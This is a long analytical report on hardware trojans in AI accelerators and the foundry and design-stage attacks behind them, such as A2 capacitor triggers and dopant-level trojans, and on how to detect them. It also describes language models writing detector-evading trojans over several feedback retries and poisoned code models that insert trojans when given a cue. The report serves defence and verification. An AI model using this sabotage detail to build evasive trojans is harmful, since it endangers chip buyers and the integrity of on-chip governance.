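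Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Microsemi sold the chips and the researchers had a patented scanning technique to sell. But it lasted so long mainly because examining the chip could not settle it. The evidence about intent came from software files and the manufacturer's word. In their conference slides, Skorobogatov and Woods accept that an outsider cannot tell a trojan from a backdoor or an undocumented feature, and the chip they had studied closely was relatively old and simple. A foreign buyer who finds an undocumented test mode in an AI accelerator should expect the same argument with NVIDIA, and would have even less chance of settling it.

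### Real cases and research designs

Other well-known cases are weaker evidence still. King and colleagues list several products tampered with before delivery, including iPods that shipped with a virus in 2006 and typewriters that Russian agents altered to spy on the US embassy in Moscow. None of these involved a malicious circuit. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) cites Bloomberg's "Big Hack" reports as a notable example of a hardware trojan, but these were allegations about changes to computer motherboards rather than to the inside of a chip.

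None of these cases is a confirmed trojan in a commercial chip, but they show that states are willing to tamper with equipment on its way to a customer. It is hard to infer how common trojans are, because a company that found one in its products would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service might prefer to exploit it.

Most of what researchers know therefore comes from trojans they built themselves. These are good evidence of what is possible and how little logic it takes, but much weaker evidence of whether a detector would catch a real saboteur's trojan, which would be designed for one particular chip and not published.

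Many automated trojan detectors use a neural network trained to recognise infected designs, with each design represented as a graph of connected signals. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) describes one that found 92.3 per cent of the trojans in its own dataset. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, point out that public test designs are hand-made and much smaller than industrial chips, which can have millions of internal connections. When they inserted trojan-like circuits into netlists of industrial size, representative detectors failed to find them. Both results may well be correct, but the second is more relevant to an AI accelerator.

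### Language models that write and find trojans

Language models can now do much of the work of writing a trojan into a design. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the code of a circuit and a general description of the trojan they wanted. When a detector caught the result, the model received the detector's report and tried again, for up to four attempts. The trojan eventually got past the detector in 36 per cent of the 64 combinations of model, circuit and type of trojan. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2 of its 16 cases on the first attempt and in 11 after retries.

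Sreekumar and colleagues count the other 64 per cent as detected, which overstates the detector's success. About 40 per cent of all cases failed because the code did not compile or broke the circuit's normal function. The detector therefore missed more than half of the trojans that worked, including 11 of the 12 working ones from Claude Opus 4.5.

More training data did not help by itself. A well-known detector, trained on only 23 public designs, had caught none of 14 trojans that language models wrote for an earlier study. Sreekumar and colleagues rebuilt it and trained it on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones, but a single model still caught none. They then trained four models, one for each type of trojan, and counted a design as infected if any of them flagged it. Together the four models caught 7 of the 14.

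AI models cannot be relied on to refuse to write trojans. Sreekumar and colleagues left out GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse such requests, but Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues used it in *CITADEL* (2026) to write trojans into several designs, including an encryption circuit and a processor. All the altered code was valid, and large-scale random simulation exposed none of the trojans. A person still chose the weakness to exploit and the signal to alter. The stealth result is also limited, because the model was asked only for a trigger with a probability below 0.01 per cent, and one near that limit would fire about once in 10,000 random inputs. A saboteur who wanted to get past factory tests would need a far rarer trigger.

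An engineer could also add a trojan unknowingly by using a code-writing model that an attacker poisoned during training. A particular cue in the engineer's request makes the model include a trojan in the code it writes. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence that works while the model is generating code, and reports that it remained effective on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It leaves attacks that hide the cue among the circuit's functional requirements to future work.

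Language models look better at finding trojans than the graph detectors do, at least on small designs. Xiao and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to convert code into numerical summaries, which a second program classifies. The system scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trojans found. However, GPT-4.1 had written all the trojans, and about 80 per cent of the designs in the dataset contained one. On that dataset, a program that called every design infected would score about 0.89. In a real accelerator almost all of the code is presumably clean, so false alarms matter much more. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 clean modules would give engineers 100 false alarms to investigate.

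Newer models than the ones in these studies will probably be better at both writing and finding trojans, and it is hard to predict which side will gain more. The defender does have one advantage, because a suspicion about a design is something that other tools can test. Hasan and colleagues demonstrated this on part of NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has published. Their automated system used language models to examine the module that passes configuration commands to the rest of the accelerator. It identified a missing permission check, wrote tests for it and ran them in simulation, where 30 of 31 commands reached other units unchecked. (The last went to an address with no unit behind it.)

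This was not a trojan, and it may not be a flaw, since the module could rely on checks elsewhere in the chip. But a saboteur who wanted to weaken a protection might leave out such a check, and the simulation would have given the same result. Hasan and colleagues recommend that engineers confirm a language model's findings by simulation and formal proof.

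## Trojans that a foundry can add to a sound design

A chip can contain a trojan even when its design is clean, because the foundry makes the masks and runs the machines. A saboteur there has to alter someone else's layout without disrupting nearby circuits or making the chip fail the factory's tests. Any such change makes the chip differ from the approved layout, so a verifier who has the layout can in principle look for the difference. Much of the research on foundry trojans therefore concerns changes so small or unusual that an inspector would miss them.

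### Gates, wires and transistors

Design software places a chip's gates in rows, leaving gaps because the wires need room. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of Michigan, reports that gates occupy 60 to 70 per cent of the area in a typical layout. The software puts filler cells, which do no computing, into the gaps. A saboteur can replace some filler cells with trojan gates without moving anything else.

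New gates also need wires, which the attacker has to run through whatever routing space the designer left free. Each connection to an existing wire adds a small electrical load that delays the wire's signal, so the signal's path must have time to spare within each clock tick. *TroLLoc* (2024), a proposal for protecting layouts, lists empty sites, free wire tracks and spare time among the resources that a defender should deny an attacker. It also lists knowledge of the netlist's structure, since an attacker who wants a particular target has to work out which gates belong to it.

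A foundry can also change the transistors while leaving every gate and wire in place. Transistors depend on doping, which means adding traces of other elements to the silicon. A saboteur could change the doping of a few transistors by altering the masks, or of all of them by adjusting the manufacturing process. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to adjust the process so that the whole chip wears out early. A defender would have to destroy and measure many chips to detect this. But the wear would vary at random from chip to chip, so the saboteur could not choose which chips failed first.

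A saboteur who wanted more control used to face a trade-off. A trojan with a well-hidden trigger needed a good deal of extra logic, which inspection or power measurements might find, while one small enough to escape them was always on, so testing might expose it. Yang and colleagues described this trade-off in their conference slides and then looked for a trojan that avoided it.

### A trigger made from a capacitor

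The A2 trojan replaces the logic of a digital trigger with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The trigger connects to one wire in the processor. Each time that wire switches on, a very small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one, and the larger one's voltage rises slightly. Some of the charge leaks away between switches, so the voltage stays near zero if the wire switches only occasionally. A rapid burst of switching adds charge faster than it can leak, and once the voltage reaches a threshold, the trigger activates the payload.

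Yang and colleagues give a formula for the size of each step. With a term for leakage added, the change in voltage from one switch to the next is roughly

Δ*V* = *r*(*S* − *V*) − *L*

where *S* is the supply voltage, *V* is the voltage on the larger capacitor just before the switch, and *L* is the voltage lost to leakage before the next one. The fraction *r* is the small capacitor's share of the two capacitors' total capacitance. The steps shrink as *V* rises, and the voltage stops climbing when each step only replaces what has leaked, at *V* = *S* − *L*/*r*.

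To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the supply is 1 volt, *r* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5 volts. Without leakage, the voltage would rise to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27, and pass the threshold on the seventh switch. If 0.02 volts leak away between switches, it passes on the ninth. If the wire switches only a quarter as often, about 0.08 volts leak away each time, and the voltage never gets above 0.3.

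The trigger therefore responds to how fast the wire switches, not how many times it has switched. A digital counter could add up rare events over months of normal use and eventually activate the trojan by accident. The capacitor instead returns to zero within microseconds of a burst ending, which also means that an investigator who examines the chip later finds the trigger in its resting state.

A saboteur can make accidental activation even rarer by requiring two such triggers, on different wires, to be active at once. Temperature can also be part of the condition, because charge leaks faster from a hot chip. Yang and colleagues suggest that a saboteur could tune the circuit to work at the North Pole but not in the tropics. A buyer who tested chips only in a warm laboratory would then be unable to set off the trojan.

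### The malicious chip of 2016

Simulation could not show whether A2 would work. Digital simulators do not model the charge on a capacitor, and simulators that do are too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles. Yang and colleagues therefore added the trojan to the layout of the OR1200, a processor whose design is public, and had real chips made. They believe it was the first openly malicious processor ever fabricated.

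The chip measured 2.1 square millimetres and was made on a 65 nm process, already old in 2016. Its gates filled 80 per cent of the available area, more than usual, but space for the trojan was still easy to find. The basic trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about one part in 160,000 of the chip's area. A digital version that Yang and colleagues designed for comparison needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area. They describe A2 as needing as little as one gate. The trigger is actually one custom cell and the payload adds one ordinary gate, though the difference hardly matters to an inspector.

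The payload changed the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges. For the trigger, Yang and colleagues wanted a wire that normal programs rarely switch and an attacker can easily control. About 3 per cent of the processor's wires hardly switched during a benchmark program, which left many candidates. They chose the wire that signals a division by zero. Ordinary programs have no reason to divide by zero repeatedly, but the attack program did so in a tight loop and gained full control of the processor. A second version of the trojan had two triggers and needed a program that alternated between two kinds of division. Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C.

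Separate test circuits on the same chips confirmed that the rate of switching matters. At 120 million switches a second, the basic trigger went off after 7.4 switches on average. At 10.9 million it needed 11.6, and on two of the ten chips it did not go off at all.

Yang and colleagues then ran five programs from MiBench, a standard collection of 31 benchmarks for small processors. The programs did basic arithmetic, found shortest paths, computed Fourier transforms, calculated a cryptographic hash and performed a search. None of them set off either version at any of the six temperatures. This is good evidence that A2 would pass an ordinary acceptance test, but weaker evidence about years of mixed use, because five small programs cannot represent everything that a data centre runs. Even if a program did activate A2 by accident, probably no one would notice, because most software behaves the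 same whether or not it has extra privileges.

Electrical measurements would not have helped much either. The processor drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts on the benchmarks, and the readings varied by 3 microwatts. According to simulations, the trigger used at most half a microwatt. It delayed the signal on its wire by 1.2 picoseconds in a 4,000-picosecond clock period.

Communications of the ACM wrote that the danger of hardware attacks had remained theoretical until this paper, which is fair for attacks made during manufacture. The same attack might not work on an AI accelerator, though. Yang and colleagues expect a larger processor to have more suitable wires and to make the attack harder to detect, but they note that it also has several copies of the same unit, so an attacker cannot be sure which copy will be used. An accelerator has thousands of nearly identical arithmetic units,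 and a trigger attached to one of them might rarely receive the intended burst of activity. The small control processor in a root of trust would be a better target, because there are few copies of it and its decisions affect the whole chip.

Somebody also has to run the trigger program. This is easy on a rented cloud machine, where any customer can submit code, but much harder in a closed government data centre that runs only its own software. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach the trigger indirectly, for example through code on a web page or a signal received by a radar, but did not test this.

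### Detecting analog trojans and filling the empty space

Many detection methods compare a suspect chip's power use or timing with those of a golden reference, a chip or design file that the tester assumes to be free of trojans. One early version could find trojans only if they made up at least 0.01 per cent of the circuit, and A2 is less than a tenth of that size. Yang and colleagues also doubted that visual inspection would find A2, since its malicious gate looks much like the others under an electron microscope. They suggested concentrating the search around the circuits that hold security-critical bits. This makes sense for an accelerator, where the root of trust occupies a small part of the chip.

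That doubt seems too strong for an inspector who has the layout. The layout records which cell belongs in each position, so the inspector only has to notice that another cell has replaced a filler cell, without recognising the new cell as malicious. Puschner, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, has presented image-processing methods that look for such replacements.

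Yang and colleagues preferred to monitor the chip while it runs. Trusted circuits would observe the untrusted ones and raise an alarm when their behaviour departed from the specification, for instance when a program gained privileges that no instruction had granted. This approach does not depend on how the trigger works. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector on the chip itself, and noted that many existing methods wrongly assumed that every trojan consisted of digital logic. However, the foundry that might add the trojan also makes the detector, so a saboteur there could disable it. That would take a further change to the layout, which would give an inspector something else to find.

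Designers could also try to leave no room for a trojan. In a method called BISA, they fill all the empty space with working gates that the factory can test, so that removing any of them would make a test fail. Yang and colleagues argue that this works only if the added gates fill every gap, none of them is redundant and the tests cover the whole design. They also warn that the added gates leave less room for wires, which can slow the chip or make it impossible to connect. They base these claims on argument rather than experiments, but a later exercise suggests that they were right about the difficulty.

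*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which four independent teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect a set of layouts for a 7 nm process while three experts tried to insert trojans into them. Protected layouts could not contain any timing errors or break any manufacturing rules, and neither side could use filler or spare cells as a shortcut. The attackers kept devising new ways to insert trojans as the defences improved. Even the most optimised layouts had some weakness that the attackers could exploit.

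The contest is better evidence than most studies of layout defences because it tested whether trojans fitted. In an early round the organisers scored layouts by the usable space and wiring room left, but in the final round they inserted several different trojans. *TroLLoc* also recommends testing defences by inserting trojans instead of estimating vulnerability. Its defence combines a hardened layout with logic locking, which adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, so the foundry has less room for a trojan and knows less about what the circuit does.

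The result does not mean that any trojan will fit into any layout. According to the repository from Knechtel and colleagues, the six designs in the contest were cryptographic circuits, such as one for AES encryption, and the defenders submitted the netlist along with the layout, so the attackers had information that a foundry employee would have to reconstruct. But the attackers were three people working with small circuits. An accelerator is many thousands of times larger, and its designers care mostly about speed. A buyer would be unwise to accept a full layout as proof that nobody had added anything.

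### Changing the doping but not the drawn shapes

Filling the empty space does not stop a trojan that adds no circuitry. Becker (2013) presented such a trojan at a cryptographic hardware conference. He worked on the layout because a malicious factory was one of the main concerns about trojans, and few researchers had yet studied what a factory could do. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes the method in detail.

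There are two types of doping, and a transistor needs the right type in the right place. An inverter, a gate that outputs the opposite of its input, has one transistor that can connect the output to the supply voltage and another that can connect it to ground. Becker and colleagues swapped the doping in parts of both transistors, so that the output was permanently connected to the supply and never to ground. The inverter then output a 1 whatever its input was. The wires and the outlines of the transistors were exactly as the designer had drawn them.

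A gate whose output never changes would normally fail a factory test, so Becker and colleagues looked for a circuit in which the fault would not show. They chose a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator's last stage encrypts a changing 128-bit value *c* with a changing 128-bit key *K* and outputs the result. The trojan fixes every bit of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*. Someone who knows the fixed bits can then predict an output with probability 1 in 2*ⁿ* instead of 1 in 2¹²⁸.

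With *n* at 32, an attacker who could test a billion values a second would try them all in about four seconds. Searching the original generator's values would be as infeasible as searching for a 128-bit trigger. The trojan alters four of the 32 transistors in each affected storage circuit, or just under 900 transistors in total when *n* is 32.

The weakened generator still passed NIST's standard suite of randomness tests. Those tests check the output for patterns, and good encryption produces output without visible patterns even when its inputs differ in only a few bits. Intel's design also tests itself whenever the chip is switched on, by feeding a known sequence through the generator and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. The saboteur can defeat this test by simulating a few billion combinations of fixed bits to find one that produces the same checksum. The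 self-test would still catch ordinary manufacturing faults, so nobody would have reason to think it was broken.

Intel had left scan chains out of the generator for security reasons. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left the self-test as the only check on whether the circuit worked. Governance logic will involve the same conflict between security and testing, because outsiders cannot test a root of trust that they cannot probe.

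But a tester who suspected this particular trojan could probably expose it by looking for repeated outputs. With 32 bits left free, the generator can produce only about 4.3 billion different outputs. By the birthday problem, the first repeat should appear after roughly 77,000 of them, while a sound 128-bit generator would practically never repeat. A saboteur can make this test harder by leaving more bits free, but then the attacker has more values to guess. The tester also needs access to the generator's output. After Becker's paper appeared, Metzger wrote to a cryptography mailing list (*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, 2013) and called on chip companies to provide the raw random numbers as well, so that users could do the later processing themselves and bypass a trojan of this kind.

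A weak random number generator could undermine on-chip governance. Many signature schemes need a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who can guess that number can calculate the private key and use it to defeat a location check. The same flaw could expose a buyer's encrypted data to anyone who knew the fixed bits.

Becker and colleagues also used doping to make a protected encryption circuit leak its key. They weakened some transistors and permanently switched on others, so that the circuit still gave correct results but drew extra power for certain data. In a simulation, an attacker who knew what to look for could recover the key from the power use, while the common attacks they tried worked no better than before. The attacker has to measure the power, so this trojan would be of little use to a distant foreign government but would suit the chip's owner, who has physical access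 and might want to extract a key that governance logic was meant to protect.

The study's evidence that both trojans work comes from modified layouts and simulations, not from manufactured chips. But the method is practical, because companies already use altered doping commercially to stop competitors from copying their circuits.

### How Sugawara and colleagues made the doping visible

Becker and colleagues thought that their trojans would defeat optical inspection. Inspectors usually look for foundry trojans by delayering, which means removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each and comparing the pictures with the layout. If the pictures do not show doping, a trojan made only of doping will not appear. Inspectors also use delayering to establish that a sample is clean enough to be a golden reference, so the reference chip could contain such a trojan too. Becker and colleagues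 allowed that a dedicated setup might eventually identify the doping, but considered it impractical for a chip with millions of transistors.

A year after the conference talk, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could detect dopant-level changes. The researchers examined a 180 nm chip whose circuits used the same principle as Becker's trojan to hide their function from competitors. They polished the chip down to the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the lowest wires, and photographed it. An optical microscope showed no useful differences, but in the electron microscope some contacts were bright and others dark.

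Sugawara and colleagues attributed this to the electric charge that builds up during imaging. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. A contact that leads to a large conducting region can draw new electrons from it, so its voltage stays low and it looks bright. A contact with only a small region behind it stays charged and looks dark. The size of the region depends on the doping, so the contact's brightness reveals the doping type.

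Either type of doping can sit in either type of surrounding silicon, so each contact has one of four combinations. At a magnification of 1,500, one combination looked white and the other three black. Telling all four apart required a magnification of at least 6,000. Four times the magnification means up to 16 times as many images of that layer. Sugawara and colleagues meant this figure as an upper limit on the number of images, but it is the source of the claim, which Yang and colleagues repeat, that looking for doping changes costs 16 times as much as looking at the wires.

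The lower magnification might well be enough to find the trojan in the random number generator. The combination that appears white is normal for one of the two transistor types, and every storage circuit that Becker and colleagues altered has at least one transistor of that type with the wrong doping. An inspector with the layout would see a dark contact where there should be a white one. A transistor that was only weakened, by doping part of its area, could be harder to detect because its contact might look normal. Sugawara and colleagues did not test that case.

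Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a complete AES encryption circuit of 15,000 gates would take 77 pictures at the lower magnification, or about 1,200 at the higher one, which is a modest amount of work for a suspicious government. But if each picture covered the same number of gates on an H100, the whole chip would need on the order of 100 million pictures, or more than a billion at the higher magnification. They expected their estimate to scale to newer processes, but the transistors in an H100 are far smaller than the ones they photographed and have a different shape. It would make sense to look for doping changes only in the root of trust and the few other circuits where a small fault could do great harm.

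### What the attacks demand of foundry staff

Every attack that alters the masks needs somebody who can change the layout data after the designer has approved it and before the foundry makes the masks. Foundries normally make some changes at this stage, such as adding unconnected metal to keep the layers even and adjusting shapes so that they print accurately. An attacker could hide a malicious edit among these changes, but would have to get it past colleagues who check the masks against the data.

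Working out where a trojan should go is harder than adding its gates. The attackers in the 7 nm contest used commercial design software, whose functions for late corrections can add a trojan to a finished layout. But a layout contains shapes and no names, so nothing in it identifies the circuit that stores a privilege bit. Foundry employees can use standard verification software to turn the shapes back into a netlist and then simulate it. Yang and colleagues found their target in a netlist without meaningful names by running programs that changed the privilege bit at known moments and looking for a storage circuit that changed at the same moments.

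They chose the processor themselves and its specification was public, advantages that a foundry employee might lack. NVIDIA does not publish the internal design of its accelerators, so an outsider would have to find a few security circuits among tens of billions of transistors with little idea of how those circuits are supposed to behave. An accomplice at the design company could remove most of this difficulty by passing on the original netlist. Publishing the design of a root of trust would also help saboteurs as well as inspectors. This drawback is probably worth accepting, because if the design is secret, the buyer cannot check the work of either the designer or the foundry.

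A2 also requires skill in analog design. In every chip and at every working temperature, the charge has to leak slowly enough for a deliberate burst to succeed but fast enough to prevent accidental triggering. Simulations predicted that the trigger would need 7 switches, close to the measured average of 7.4, but one version held its charge for only about a quarter as long as predicted. A saboteur who could not make test chips first would risk a trojan that never worked or one that went off during testing, though foundry engineers have the best models of their own transistors. The attack also needs somebody outside the foundry who can run the trigger program years later.

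The doping attack on the random number generator needs no empty space, new wires or analog tuning, and nobody has to trigger it. But the saboteur must identify more than 200 storage circuits and know the self-test well enough to choose fixed bits that pass it. Becker and colleagues could do this because Intel had released details of the generator and its testing. Their attack on the encryption circuit took less inside knowledge, since they found a suitable gate by simulating all 512 combinations of input and mask bit. Adjusting the whole manufacturing process to make chips wear out early would take no knowledge of the circuits, but it would require help from process engineers, and other staff who monitor wafer quality might notice.

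Metzger wrote that the problem was having to trust every person in a long supply chain, not distrust of the engineers. This describes the buyer's position well, but it may overstate what one person could do. A lone employee with access to the mask data and a published target might be able to make a doping change. Inserting A2 into a modern accelerator would more likely take a small group with different skills, probably including someone at the chip's designer. A government that controlled the foundry or had recruited several of its staff could assemble such a group.

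Such a government would have trouble aiming the trojan at a particular country. A trojan meant for one foreign buyer would also reach American cloud companies and everyone else who bought chips made with the same masks, and any of them might find it. The saboteur could avoid this by making separate masks for one customer's order, but that would involve more people and leave more records. It would also produce two versions of a chip that should be identical, which a buyer could discover by comparing samples from different sources.

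## Electrical tests and DARPA's TRUST programme

A buyer can compare finished accelerators without opening them by having a laboratory measure their power draw, radio emissions and the time they take over each calculation. The chips still work afterwards, whereas delayering destroys them, so electrical testing is probably the only affordable way to examine every accelerator in a fleet of 100,000. In functional testing, the laboratory tries to trigger a trojan and observe its payload. In side-channel testing, it checks for the small changes in power, timing or emissions that extra circuitry causes, even while the trojan is dormant.

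### Functional tests aimed at rare signals

Random inputs have almost no chance of setting off a well-chosen trigger, but a tester who has the netlist can do better. The University of New Mexico (UNM) lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017) describe one method, by Wolff and colleagues. A simulator first finds the wires that seldom take one of their two values, since a saboteur would probably connect a trigger to those. Other software then works out inputs that make several of these rare values occur together and carry any payload's effect to an output the tester can see.

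According to the slides, this can find most small trojans that respond to the values on a group of wires at one moment. Larger groups are harder to cover because there are far more of them. A design with 10,000 rare wires has about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, but about 2.5 × 10²⁷ groups of eight. One input can cover many groups at once, but the saboteur needs only a few more gates to enlarge the group. Triggers that wait for a sequence, count clock ticks or respond to the rate of switching, as A2 does, are a different problem because no single input sets them off.

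A saboteur can also connect the trojan to the signal that puts the chip into test mode, so that the trojan stays off during testing. UNM concludes that scan chains do not improve security against trojans and that testers have to run the chip in its normal mode, where they have much less control over its internal signals.

Salmani and colleagues proposed adding dummy registers to a chip's design so that signals that very rarely change do so more often. If the output of a trigger gate changes with probability *P* on each clock tick, a tester waits 1/*P* − 1 ticks on average for the first change. Raising *P* from one in a million to one in a thousand would cut the average wait from about a million ticks to about a thousand. But the designer has to add the registers before manufacture, so the method is of little use to a buyer who suspects the designer.

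### Fingerprinting a chip by its power use

Side-channel tests do not need the payload to act. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) set out the basic method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, and much of the later research builds on it. They worked mainly with power, which the UNM slides break down as

*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*)*fN* + *IV*

where *V* is the supply voltage, *C* the electrical capacity that the gates have to charge, *Q* the charge that briefly leaks through a gate as it switches, *f* the clock frequency, *N* the amount of switching and *I* the steady leakage current. The first term depends on what the chip is doing. The second depends mainly on how many gates it has, so even a dormant trojan adds to it. A tester can slow the clock to shrink the first term and see the leakage more clearly.

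The method has five steps:

1. The tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same inputs on each many times, and averages the readings. Averaging removes random errors of measurement, and 10,000 repetitions reduce them by a factor of 100.
2. The tester calculates the typical power trace, a record of power over time, and how each chip departs from it. These departures come from manufacturing and do not average away, because they are real differences between chips.
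3. A statistical analysis separates the ways in which the chips vary a lot from the ways in which they hardly vary at all.
4. The tester delayers the sample chips and compares them with the layout. If they are clean, their traces become the golden reference.
5. The tester runs the same inputs on every remaining chip and flags any that departs from the reference in a way that clean chips do not.

Suppose three clean chips draw 90, 100 and 110 milliwatts at one moment, and 45, 50 and 55 at another. Each reading varies by up to 10% either side of the middle value, but the first is always twice the second. A suspect chip that draws 100 and then 52 would be well within the normal range on both readings, and only the ratio would show that it was different. Real traces have thousands of readings and less exact ratios, but the principle is the same.

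### What 0.01 per cent means on an accelerator

Agrawal and colleagues reported that they could detect trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit, or between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of its size. Two later accounts give the same lower figure but different upper ones. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) gives a range of 0.01 to 1.4 per cent of the circuit, and the UNM slides give 0.01 to 10 per cent.

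The figure of 0.01 per cent therefore seems right, but it comes from simulations of encryption circuits, not from manufactured chips. It also depends on how much the chips vary. Agrawal and colleagues modelled variations of ±2, ±5 and ±7.5 per cent, and Jin and Makris warn that the method could miss small trojans at the highest level of variation.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a detection threshold of 0.01 per cent is 8 million transistors. That is roughly 1,500 times the size of the hidden mode that King and colleagues added to a processor in 2008, which took about 5,400. A saboteur could add 200 of Petrie's licence-checking blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, before reaching the threshold. Even this threshold depends on the method working as well on an accelerator as on a small encryption circuit, which is doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller trojans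 in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the design process, and an H100 is hundreds of times larger than that.

Manufacturing variation is the main reason for the limit. No factory can make every transistor the same width or dope it identically, so two clean chips may differ in power by, say, 5 per cent. That is 500 times the effect of a trojan that adds 0.01 per cent. Fingerprinting can remove variation that follows a pattern, but some is random. According to the UNM slides, smaller transistors vary more, and each one contributes a smaller share of a larger chip's signal. Both effects make testing harder as chipmaking advances. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026), which applies a newer kind of neural network to power traces, still lists manufacturing variation and environmental noise among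 the obstacles.

A2's trigger would be even harder to detect from a chip's power draw. In simulation it used at most half a microwatt, less than a billionth of the 700 watts an H100 can draw.

### Measuring one path or one region at a time

Testers can partly avoid the problem of size by measuring a small part of the chip. Jin and Makris did this by measuring signal delays. A trojan that alters a signal has to put at least one gate in the signal's path, and that gate adds the same delay whether the chip has a thousand gates or a billion.

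They simulated an encryption circuit of about 3,100 gates. Running 163 input patterns and timing 64 outputs gave 10,432 delays for each chip. For each output, they condensed the chip's 163 delays into three numbers and plotted them as a point in three-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the points of 990 clean chips. A suspect chip passed only if each of its 64 points lay in or near the shape for that output.

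The method caught every trojan that altered a signal, although each had only about four gates and the delays varied by up to 7.5 per cent. A fourth trojan, a counter that only monitored a wire, slowed the wire's signal much less, and Jin and Makris concluded that the method needed more work for trojans of that kind.

The perfect score probably overstates the method's accuracy. Gate delays varied from one simulated chip to another, but apparently not between identical gates on the same chip, although they do on real chips. Also, the shape used to separate clean chips from infected ones was drawn around all 990 clean chips, so none of them could be flagged. A fair estimate of false alarms would need clean chips that were not used to draw the shape.

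A2's trigger also only monitors a wire, and its delay of 1.2 picoseconds is far below the steps of about 25 picoseconds that the on-chip timer in the UNM slides can resolve. Ismari and colleagues used that timer and averaged each path's delay over many chips. Random manufacturing differences average out, but a trojan present in every chip adds the same delay each time, so in principle this method could reveal delays smaller than the timer's step. However, it needs a simulation of the clean design for comparison, and the designer must agree to build in the timer.

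According to UNM, Aarestad and colleagues measured leakage on 45 real chips made on an IBM 65 nm process. Each chip had a grid of 4,000 places where a transistor could draw extra current to imitate a trojan. The researchers measured the current through four power connections separately and plotted the readings in pairs. Clean chips lay close to a line, like the two readings in the example above, and the researchers treated a chip as suspicious if it fell more than three standard deviations away. They detected more of the imitation trojans after correcting for differences in the chips' power wiring.

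This is better evidence than a simulation, but the conditions favoured detection. The smallest imitation trojan drew 8 microamps, or about 7 microwatts, which is about 14 times as much as A2. The clean readings came from the same chips with the imitation switched off, which a buyer could not do with a real trojan.

A tester would have to divide an H100 into about 1,500 regions, and measure each one separately, for the hidden mode from 2008 to make up 0.01 per cent of the circuit being measured. A buyer could hardly do this through the power supply, because the package joins the chip's many power connections together. Electromagnetic probes are more promising, because a small antenna just above the chip picks up mostly what is directly beneath it. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) lists this fine resolution among the method's advantages.

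### Where the golden reference comes from

Fingerprinting can only show that a chip differs from the reference. If the reference chips contain the trojan, every infected chip passes the test and a clean one might fail it.

Delayering the reference chips is a reasonable solution when a foundry has added a trojan to some chips but not others. It works less well for a foreign buyer who suspects the designer, because the reference chips would contain the same trojan as the rest. Delayering would reveal it only if the buyer had a layout that was known to be clean. The buyer couldn't rely on a layout from NVIDIA, for example, if NVIDIA was the designer it suspected.

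Much recent research aims to detect trojans without a reference. According to the 2026 paper on electromagnetic validation, most such methods still need golden data or a set of examples already labelled as clean or infected, which buyers seldom have. The paper's own method sorts a chip's emissions into groups and looks for readings outside the main one, so the chip in effect acts as its own reference, but the method works only if the trojan becomes active during the measurements. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) deals with trojans that are always active. Neither method covers a trojan that stays dormant until it receives a 128-bit value. Dormant trojans leave some trace, and *PATCH-FFT* (2026) looks for it in the signal's frequencies, but a method that learns what is normal from the suspect chip alone may well treat a dormant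 trojan as part of the normal circuit.

A buyer can still use fingerprinting to check whether the chips in a shipment match one another. The buyer doesn't need the chip's layout or NVIDIA's help to do this. The check could reveal a swapped chip or a batch made with different masks, if the difference were large enough.

### The warning of 2005

The US military faced a similar problem before AI chips became important. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, warned that chip factories were moving abroad and that a foreign foundry might add unauthorised circuits to military chips. Its report, *High Performance Microchip Supply*, concluded that neither extensive electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip.

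An appendix to the report gives some of the reasoning. Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, thought it unlikely that anyone could verify a foreign-made chip without destroying it. He argued that finding the right test signals was probably computationally intractable, and that any imaging method would have to resolve individual transistors through the package and the upper layers. He also suggested comparing the cost of verification with that of building or upgrading a small factory. His view was expert judgement in a briefing slide, not an experimental result. Two years later, Agrawal and colleagues showed that electrical tests could at least detect fairly large trojans, though Goodall's pessimism has held up well for small ones.

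### How DARPA organised TRUST

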